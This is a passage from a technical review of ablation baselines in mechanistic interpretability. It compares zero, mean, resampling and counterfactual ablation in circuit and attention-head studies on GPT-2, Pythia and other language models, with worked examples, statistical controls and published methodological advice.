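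Miller and colleagues' view conflicts with Li and Janson's when two baselines preserve and remove the same information. On IOI, a mean over three-name prompts and a draw from the same prompts both keep the sentence structure and remove information about which name is repeated. The circuit has to supply the same information in both tests, yet it scored lower under resampling. For Miller and colleagues, choosing between these baselines is another free choice of method that partly defines the task. Li and Janson's argument implies that the extra loss must come from what the resampled values add.

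An argument from linearity supports Li and Janson here. If the later layers were linear, the average logit difference would be the same under both baselines, so the gap that Miller and colleagues found for whole heads comes from nonlinear responses to the replacements. The gap is therefore weak evidence about which information the circuit supplies.

Resampling can still test a claim that a constant baseline cannot: that everything outside the circuit is irrelevant to the answer, so its values could come from any other prompt. Causal scrubbing tests this kind of claim. In the sports example the claim is false, even though the circuit picks the right sport under mean ablation, because the rest of the model carries enough evidence to overturn the circuit's answer. Resampling is less suited to testing the weaker claim that the circuit contains enough information to answer, because the false evidence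 it introduces interferes with the test.

Li and Janson's measure gives a single answer only after the researcher has chosen the texts, the loss and what the constant may depend on. In the compiled model, fitting the least harmful constant separately at each position would make the position connection unnecessary, while fitting the least harmful single constant for all positions would make it necessary. These choices define the task much as Miller and colleagues say, but once they are fixed, switching between a mean and a resampled value no longer changes what the circuit has to supply.

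### Is the mean a substitute for resampling?

Participants in the same online discussion considered whether mean ablation has any use except as an approximation to resampling that takes less compute. One of the paper's authors replied that resampling takes no more compute, since both methods only swap in different values. The author added that one reason to prefer the mean is that a resampled value pushes the model towards one particular wrong answer.

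The reader then explained that the expensive method they had in mind averages over many resampled runs. Let $x$ be the values inside the circuit, $y$ the values outside it, and $f(x, y)$ the resulting output. The quantities are

$$\text{mean ablation: } f(x, \mathbb{E}[y]) \qquad \text{one resampled run: } f(x, y') \qquad \text{target: } \mathbb{E}_{y'}[f(x, y')]$$

In this view, mean ablation and a single resampled run both approximate the target with little compute. If $f$ is linear in $y$, the mean gives the target exactly. Most faithfulness scores are not linear, however, and the approximation can be very poor.

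The invented sports circuit shows how much the results can differ. Suppose the total evidence is 5. The circuit adds 2 to the logit of the right sport, and the rest of the model adds 3 to the logit of whichever sport its own prompt is about.

| Values outside the circuit | Logit of the right sport | Highest wrong logit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the three sports | 3 | 1 | 100% |
| Drawn from any of the three sports | 5 or 2 | 0 or 3 | 33% |
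| Drawn only from the other two sports | 2 | 3 | 0% |

The target in the discussion corresponds to the 33%, since a random player plays the right sport a third of the time. Mean ablation gives 100% for the same circuit, so it does not approximate that figure. It does match the average logits over many random draws, which are 3 for the right sport and 1 for each of the others. The two figures differ because the 33% comes from picking the winning sport separately on every draw, while mean ablation averages the logits first.

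The score is also 0% because Miller and colleagues' matched prompts always concerned another sport, so their replacements depended on the original answer. Players drawn at random would sometimes have supplied evidence for the right sport. Averaging over more of the matched prompts would not have raised the score in the invented example, because they all support a wrong answer.

The reader also thought that a clearly stated question has a correct kind of ablation, and the author agreed that this was the paper's point. Researchers can accept that many questions are legitimate and still reject a baseline for a particular question.

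### Testing circuits under a new baseline

If the baseline helps to define the task, a circuit found with one baseline may fail under another. Two 2026 studies give examples. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model uses different circuits to copy rare and common words. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five words again. It should then predict the target.

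They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a mixed control set. For each of these five conditions, they ran ACDC three times on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits. For each ablated connection, they substituted its value from a matched prompt in which random words replaced the second copy of the five-word sequence. They call this resampling, but it is another case of counterfactual ablation.

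Under this baseline, the circuits in the four larger models had average accuracies between 0.88 and 0.96. Mean ablation, using the average at each position over the changed prompts, lowered circuit accuracy to between 0.14 and 0.68 across all five models. Under zero ablation, the accuracy of the circuits in the three largest models was close to zero.

The design explains at least part of this drop. The matched prompt has the same target word at the same position as the original, so an ablated connection can still carry that word's identity, and the circuit only has to supply what depends on the repetition. Averaging over many prompts also removes the target's identity, so the circuit must carry that to the end too. Zero ablation further removes positional information and the components' constant outputs. The circuit therefore has to supply more under each successive baseline, as Miller and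 colleagues' account predicts.

ACDC also selected the circuits for their performance under the counterfactual baseline, which gives that baseline an advantage. A fair comparison would require a new search under each of the other baselines. The resulting larger circuits might work well, and their extra connections would show what the counterfactual baseline had supplied to the original circuits.

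The baseline also affected the study's main question. The circuits for different bands contained different connections, which might mean that each band has its own mechanism. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections shared by all five conditions, added those found for only one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy on that condition and on the others. In the table, a gain of 0.1 is ten percentage points.

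| Model | Counterfactual: own / other | Mean: own / other | Zero: own / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.122 / 0.099 | 0.115 / 0.099 | −0.115 / −0.127 |
| 160M | 0.304 / 0.282 | 0.401 / 0.386 | 0.127 / 0.127 |
| 410M | 0.450 / 0.434 | 0.361 / 0.293 | 0.001 / 0.002 |
| 1B | 0.513 / 0.485 | 0.427 / 0.358 | 0.001 / 0.001 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 / 0.733 | 0.141 / 0.093 | 0.004 / 0.003 |

Under counterfactual ablation, the added connections helped their own condition about two or three percentage points more than they helped the others, and this advantage was statistically significant in every model. Under zero ablation, the advantage was at most about one point, and under mean ablation it was not significant in any model. The paper concludes that the small advantage comes from the counterfactual baseline, not from real specialisation.

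The figures do not support that conclusion well. In the three largest models, zero ablation left almost no accuracy, so no advantage could appear. In the smallest model, adding the connections made the circuit worse. Only the 160M model gives a usable comparison, and there the advantage did vanish. Under mean ablation, the advantage in the three largest models was 4.8 to 6.9 points, larger than under counterfactual ablation. It was not statistically significant, but that does not mean it was zero.

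The study's broader finding, that most of what these connections add is useful for words of any frequency, is more secure. Connections found for one condition helped the other conditions at least 81% as much as their own under counterfactual ablation, and at least 66% as much under mean ablation. Under zero ablation, most of the gains were negative or too small to give a ratio.

Specifying the baseline may determine the task, but it does not single out one circuit that performs it. In the study, repeated searches with the same band and baseline returned different circuits. In the 1.4B model, only 21 to 27% of connections appeared in all three runs, yet the circuits worked almost equally well on one another's test data.

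*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) changes the model to fit the circuit. The method repeatedly cuts the least important connections and trains a small set of added weights until what remains reproduces the original model's predictions. It uses counterfactual ablation throughout, on the grounds that zero ablation would mix the effect of removing a connection with the effect of an unfamiliar input.

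On the Python documentation task, the final circuits in three of the altered models answered between 97 and 100% of prompts correctly under counterfactual ablation. Switching to mean ablation reduced the score to 0.00 for a circuit of 64 connections in Gemma-3-1B and for one of 512 connections in Llama-3.2-3B, but only to 0.92 for a circuit of 512 connections in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B.

Guessing among the four possible arguments would score 0.25, so the two scores of 0.00 suggest that the replacement activations consistently biased the models towards wrong arguments, in addition to removing information about the right one. Such a bias would be surprising for mean ablation, because an average over many prompts should not favour any particular answer.

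Training may have caused some of this sensitivity. The added weights learned to work with counterfactual values in place of the missing connections, so they could have come to rely on what those values supplied. But Senthil Kumar found similar sensitivity in circuits from unaltered models when a comparable share of connections was ablated, and the circuits that withstood other baselines generally kept most of the model. This suggests that the number of ablated connections also matters.

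These results are the opposite of what Miller and colleagues found on the same kind of task, where the circuit scored higher under mean ablation than under resampling. The models, circuits and matched prompts all differ, so the reversal has many possible causes. The two sets of results do show that mean ablation doesn't always give the higher score.

### Keeping a circuit and removing it

Most of the scores so far come from keeping a circuit and ablating the rest of the model. Removing the circuit instead, as in the sports-facts study, can lead to a different judgment, partly because the two tests replace very different numbers of activations with baseline values.

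In Pythia 1.4B, the copying circuits contain about 2.8% of the model's 80,581 connections. Removing one replaces roughly 2,300 connections, while keeping only the circuit replaces the other 78,300 or so. If every replacement added a small error in the same direction, the total error would be about 35 times as large in the test that keeps the circuit. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but the baseline could still affect the result of that test far more.

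Removal gave clear results in both of the 2026 studies. For 69 of the 75 copying circuits, removing the circuit under counterfactual ablation reduced accuracy to zero, and for the other six, the model got only one test prompt in 225 right at most. Senthil Kumar removed the small circuits from the altered models and compared the result with removing equally many random connections:

| Task | Intact | Circuit removed | Random connections removed |
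|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Copying a repeated word | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Python documentation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The IOI and agreement tests offer two choices, so guessing would score 0.50. The documentation circuits are clearly necessary under the baseline used to find them, but two circuits for the same task scored 0.00 on their own under mean ablation. A circuit can be necessary for a behaviour and still depend on other components for information that the task's matched prompts happen to preserve.

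The effect of removing a circuit also depends on the baseline. On the agreement task, removing the circuit brought accuracy well below chance because the replacement values came from prompts that required the other form of the verb. A constant that favoured neither form would probably have left accuracy nearer to 0.50. The low score confirms that the circuit carries the answer, but the part of the drop below 0.50 reflects the wrong answer in the replacement values.

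What counts as keeping a circuit also varies. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the connections shared by all five conditions under two standards. The strict standard kept only those connections, while the lenient one kept every outgoing connection of the components where they start. Accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62 under the strict standard and between 0.51 and 0.99 under the lenient one, and the difference reached 85 percentage points in the largest model. For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found that the strict standard raised the score, so ablating more of the model does not always make a circuit look worse.

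Comparing the effects of two removals avoids some of these problems, because general damage from a baseline affects both. Li and Subramani, for example, compared removing a task's own circuit with removing other tasks' circuits. Their findings about consistency and specificity held under both zero and mean ablation.

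## What a claim about a head needs besides a baseline

Two experiments that both insert zeros can still disagree about a head, because the baseline is only one of the experimenter's choices. Miller and colleagues count six choices for circuits, including the value to insert, and the score is a further choice. A researcher can attribute a disagreement to the baseline only if nothing else changed and the gap is larger than rerunning a single baseline on new data would produce.

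In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) varied such choices in automatic circuit searches. The table gives their results for the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's. The numbers of shared connections were calculated from the published circuit sizes and overlaps.

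| Search | Connections found | Shared with the top row | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation, scores summed over prompts | 28 | 28 | 0.19 |
| Counterfactual ablation, scores summed | 16 | 16 | 0.20 |
| Separate mean for each position, scores summed | 33 | 14 | 0.41 |
| Counterfactual ablation, median score | 10 | 3 | 0.20 |

Switching from mean to counterfactual ablation removed twelve connections from the circuit and added none. The circuit changed far more when the search also used the median score instead of the sum. Someone who compared only the top and bottom rows might blame the baseline for a difference that comes largely from how the search combines scores.

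Resampling the data can change a circuit as much as changing the baseline. Méloux and colleagues kept the baseline fixed and repeated the search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. Averaged over three models and three tasks, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of the connections that appeared in either, close to the 57% shared by the first two circuits in the table. For a single head, the experimenter can run both baselines on the same prompts, subtract one effect from the other for each prompt, and resample the prompts to see how stable the average difference is.

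### Ablating the wrong numbers

An ablation can also remove something other than the intended head. Huang found such an error while auditing an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 small. Each of the 12 heads in a layer outputs 64 numbers, which are stacked into a vector of 768. The output projection turns this into another vector of 768 numbers, the layer's update to the residual stream. To remove a head, the program divided this update into 12 slices of 64 numbers and set one slice to zero. But the projection had already mixed the heads' outputs, so no slice corresponded to a single head.

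Suppose a layer has two heads that output the single numbers 2 and 1, and the projection computes their sum and their difference, so the update is (3, 1). Zeroing the first head's output before the projection leaves (1, −1). Zeroing the first slice of the update after the projection leaves (0, 1), which removes only part of each head's contribution.

Huang compared the two methods on the task of completing a repeated four-word sequence. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057 (0.110 for ranks), and the lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001, and the lists again did not overlap. Both methods insert zeros, so papers could describe them in the same words. In Li and Janson's test, the rank correlation between zero and counterfactual ablation was 0.590. The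 tasks and scores differ, but ablating in the wrong place can matter more than the choice of baseline.

Huang's corrected code includes tests that confirm that the ablation changes only the chosen head's numbers before the projection and that undoing it restores the original output exactly. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) also zeroes heads before the projection. It removes heads cumulatively in several orders and checks that every order ends at the same score once no heads remain. This check catches code that skips a head, but it would not catch the error Huang found, because zeroing every slice after the projection also removes the whole update.

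### Floors and ceilings in accuracy

GPT-2 small completed 99.5% of Huang's word sequences correctly but solved none of the arithmetic problems used as a control, so ablation could not lower its accuracy there. Ablation could lower accuracy on the word sequences, but only if it changed the model's top-ranked word.

The log-probability of the right answer avoids both limits. On the copying task it averaged −0.83 nats, a probability of about 44%. Ablating one of the five heads that Huang selected lowered it by 0.412 nats on average, to a probability of about 29%, at which the right word can still be the model's top prediction.

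Accuracy can also make baselines with similar effects appear to disagree. Suppose the right answer leads by 3.0 logits on every prompt, and ablating the head reduces that lead to 0.2 with one baseline and −0.2 with another. The drops are 2.8 and 3.2 logits, but accuracy is 100% with the first baseline and 0% with the second. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise against using accuracy to find important components, though they accept it for confirming a finished circuit.

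Log-probability also has a ceiling. Raising the right answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 nats to its log-probability, although its logit rises by about 2.3 relative to the alternatives.

### Matched heads and unrelated tasks

The five heads with the largest effects in any model will look impressive, partly because the researcher chose them for their large effects. Huang therefore compared the selected heads' effects with those of 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets of other heads from the same layers, using only the half of the prompts not used for the selection. The second comparison matters because four of the selected heads are in the first two layers, where ablating any head might do more damage.

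Heads from the same layers had an average effect of 0.051 nats, close to the 0.029 for random heads. None of the 1,000 draws of either kind reached the selected heads' 0.412, so the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1} = \frac{0 + 1}{1000 + 1} \approx 0.001$$

where $k$ is the number of draws that match or exceed the selected heads and $B$ is the total number of draws. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains that adding 1 to both numbers keeps the rate of false positives within the chosen limit. It also proposes a different comparison, which applies the whole method to models with randomised weights. Random heads show whether the selected heads stand out within a model, while random weights show whether the method would produce an equally convincing result from a model that had learned nothing.

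To test whether the heads matter specifically for copying, Huang subtracted their effect on arithmetic from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, compared with 0.011 for random heads (p = 0.078). Huang then reran the test with 500 prompts per task, having committed to report the result whatever it was, and the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The heads still affected copying more than either comparison group did, so the rerun weakens only the claim of specificity. In DistilGPT2, the selected heads passed the specificity test (p = 0.001).

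Arithmetic is a poor control here because GPT-2 small cannot do it, and lowering the log-probability of an answer the model never gives does not damage an ability. A better control would be a task that the model performs well and that does not require copying.

Huang acknowledges using only zero ablation, and that part of the effect could come from values that never occurred in training. The controls do not rule this out. With a linear readout, the effect of zeroing a head is $m^2 + s^2$, so choosing the largest effects favours heads with large average outputs. Those averages change little on new prompts. The ranking of heads was almost identical on the two halves of the data (a rank correlation of 0.974), but this could happen even if the heads passed on no information about the text.

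Running the controls under every baseline would help, as Li and Janson did for circuits. On IOI, the tenfold gap in loss between resampling and optimal ablation shrinks to about fourfold when each circuit's loss is divided by the loss of random circuits under the same baseline. The resulting shares are 27% for resampling, 6.5% for optimal ablation, 5.8% for mean ablation and 4.5% for counterfactual ablation.

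### Published advice and its revisions

The best-known recommendations on these choices come from Zhang and Nanda (2023) and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024). Zhang and Nanda advise swapping tokens instead of adding noise to them, and measuring the logit difference instead of probability.

Zhang and Nanda's evidence against noise comes partly from one head in GPT-2 small's first layer, which signals that a name has occurred before and so helps with IOI. With noisy tokens, this head looked harmful by both probability and KL divergence. Noise also seemed to disrupt the name movers. When they restored the outputs of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, the model recovered all of its logit difference after a token swap but only 49% after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they still allow noise where matched prompts are impossible.

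They object to probability because it can't fall below zero. After the token exchange, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which required a drop of 0.027. A known harmful head lowered the probability by only 0.022, so they missed it. The logit difference has no such limit, and they detected the head with it.

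The choice of tokens to corrupt also mattered. Corrupting the second mention of the repeated name failed to reveal most of the name movers, but corrupting the first mention and the answer revealed all three with almost every technique.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend replacing a component's activations with those from a matched prompt, rather than with zeros or means, in most situations. They suggest prompts that differ narrowly for exploring what a component tracks, and a wide range of prompts for confirming a circuit. They also advise computing several scores, because even the logit difference, which they trust most, can mislead when an experimenter restores outputs in a run on a changed prompt. The changed prompt makes the wrong answer likely, so a replacement that only damages the model can reduce the wrong answer's lead and look like a recovery.

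Later researchers keep much of this advice but doubt that one setting can serve every purpose. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use the logit difference in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, but note that no score is perfect and that the score and the matched prompt both help define the task. They fix one matched prompt for each test prompt so that they test all methods on the same task.

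Mueller and colleagues also tested one search method with three baselines. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the distance between circuit and model (zero is best) was 0.03 for counterfactual ablation, 0.29 for mean ablation and 0.30 for a version of optimal ablation. Random circuits scored 0.75. They note that counterfactual ablation has an advantage here because the test also uses it. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit and measured how well each search recovered its connections, with 1 as a perfect score. The same method scored 0.73 with counterfactual ablation, 0.78 with mean and 0.77 with optimal. These differences are small and come from a single model, but they don't support the idea that counterfactual ablation, which uses matched prompts, is always best for finding the true circuit.

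The benchmark's faithfulness score corrects for one effect of the baseline:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(N)$ is the full model's logit difference, $m(C)$ is the circuit's, and $m(\varnothing)$ is what remains when the baseline replaces everything. Take the invented sports circuit that supplies 40% of the evidence $S$. Under mean ablation, the right sport leads by $0.4S$ with the circuit and by 0 with everything ablated, so $f = 0.4$. Under counterfactual ablation, the leads are $-0.2S$ and $-S$, which give

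$$f = \frac{-0.2S + S}{S + S} = 0.4$$

The circuit's accuracy is 100% under one baseline and 0% under the other, but its corrected score is the same under both. In a linear model, this correction removes the disagreement. In a real model, any gap that remains reflects nonlinear responses or a difference in what the baselines preserve.

Méloux and colleagues go further and advise against relying on a single intervention. They recommend varying the intervention, reporting how much the circuit changes when the data are resampled, and disclosing when a mechanism appears only under particular settings. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the circuits found in resampled searches share at least 80% of their connections on average.

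### Reading a pattern of results

The table below applies when the prompts, score and placement stay fixed and only the baseline changes. "Large" means clearly above the effects of matched heads under the same baseline.

| Effect | What it suggests | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Large under every baseline | A contribution that does not hinge on the choice | Repeat on new prompts, and on another task the model can do |
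| Large only under zero | A constant contribution, or damage from an unusual value | Insert the head's mean and shrink it gradually to zero |
| Large under resampling, small under mean | Misleading inserted values | Compare replacements from prompts with the same answer and with a different one |
| Small under every baseline | No role, or compensation by later components | Measure the direct effect with later components held fixed |

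If resampling does damage only when the inserted output comes from a prompt with a different answer, this suggests that the output carries false information about the answer. If outputs from prompts with the same answer also do damage, this suggests some other mismatch, such as sentences whose tokens do not line up. Resampling doing about twice as much damage as mean ablation needs no further explanation, because that ratio is expected with a linear readout.

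*Beyond Importance* (2026) interprets the same pattern more positively. If swapping in a component's values from another input does more damage than deleting its values, the paper treats the extra damage as a sign that the component carries content. In GPT-2 small, this classification held for both groups of components examined, whether the deletion used zeros or means, though the size of the gap changed. The two readings are compatible because false values can mislead later layers only if those layers use what the component normally supplies.

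If mean-ablating a head has a large effect but zero-ablating it has a small one, the head may be active only in the reference texts used to compute the mean. Recomputing the mean on task prompts would reveal this.

### One head, from measurements to a claim

Suppose an experimenter ablates a hypothetical head D on IOI prompts and measures the average squared change in the correct name's logit. The mean and the resampled outputs come from the same kind of prompt.

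| Baseline | Head D | Level that 95% of matched heads stay below |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Mean | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Resample | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Only the effect of zero ablation is large, which leaves two explanations. Replacing the output with $\alpha m$, a fraction of its mean, can help to separate them. With a linear readout, the effect should be

$$\Delta(\alpha) = (1 - \alpha)^2 m^2 + s^2$$

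The table gives $s^2 = 0.04$ and $m^2 = 0.68 - 0.04 = 0.64$. The formula then predicts effects of 0.08, 0.20 and 0.40 when $\alpha$ is 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Suppose the experimenter measures 0.08, 0.21 and 0.39. This close match favours a constant contribution over a malfunction near zero.

Because every prompt contains a repeated name, the constant could still be a signal of repetition. The experimenter therefore replaces the head's output with its mean over prompts with three different names and gets an effect of 0.05, so the output hardly depends on the repetition. Zeroing the head lowers the logits of both names by about 0.8 and barely changes the gap between them.

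These results would support the claim that, on these IOI prompts, the model relies on head D's average output, which raises the logits of both names by about 0.8. Variation in the head's output between prompts matters no more than it does for comparable heads, and the experiments give no evidence that the head helps choose between the names. The results would not support the claim that the head detects when a name should come next, because it might add the same constant whatever the text. The experimenter could check this with prompts where the next word is not a name.

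### Why agreement does not identify the computation

Suppose another head has a large effect under every baseline. On "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", it writes "John". It could be copying the name that occurs only once, or the second name in the sentence. If the right answer comes second in every prompt, both rules produce the same outputs. An ablation effect depends only on the head's real output, the replacement and the rest of the model, so zeros, means and resampled outputs from these prompts would each give the same result under either rule.

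Changing the prompts separates the rules. In "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the name that occurs once is still "John", but the second name is now "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda list several such changes for IOI that separately alter the names, their positions or the repetition.

A head with a known output might affect the prediction only through a later head, or it might write the answer directly while the later head amplifies it. Heimersheim and Nanda note that these arrangements look identical when an experimenter replaces a component's whole output. Path patching can distinguish them because it changes only what one chosen component receives from another, and only the second arrangement has a direct connection from the head to the output.

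Similar results from different ablation baselines can strengthen the claim that a head affects the model's output. A claim about what the head computes also needs tests of how the head's own output responds to changes in the input.
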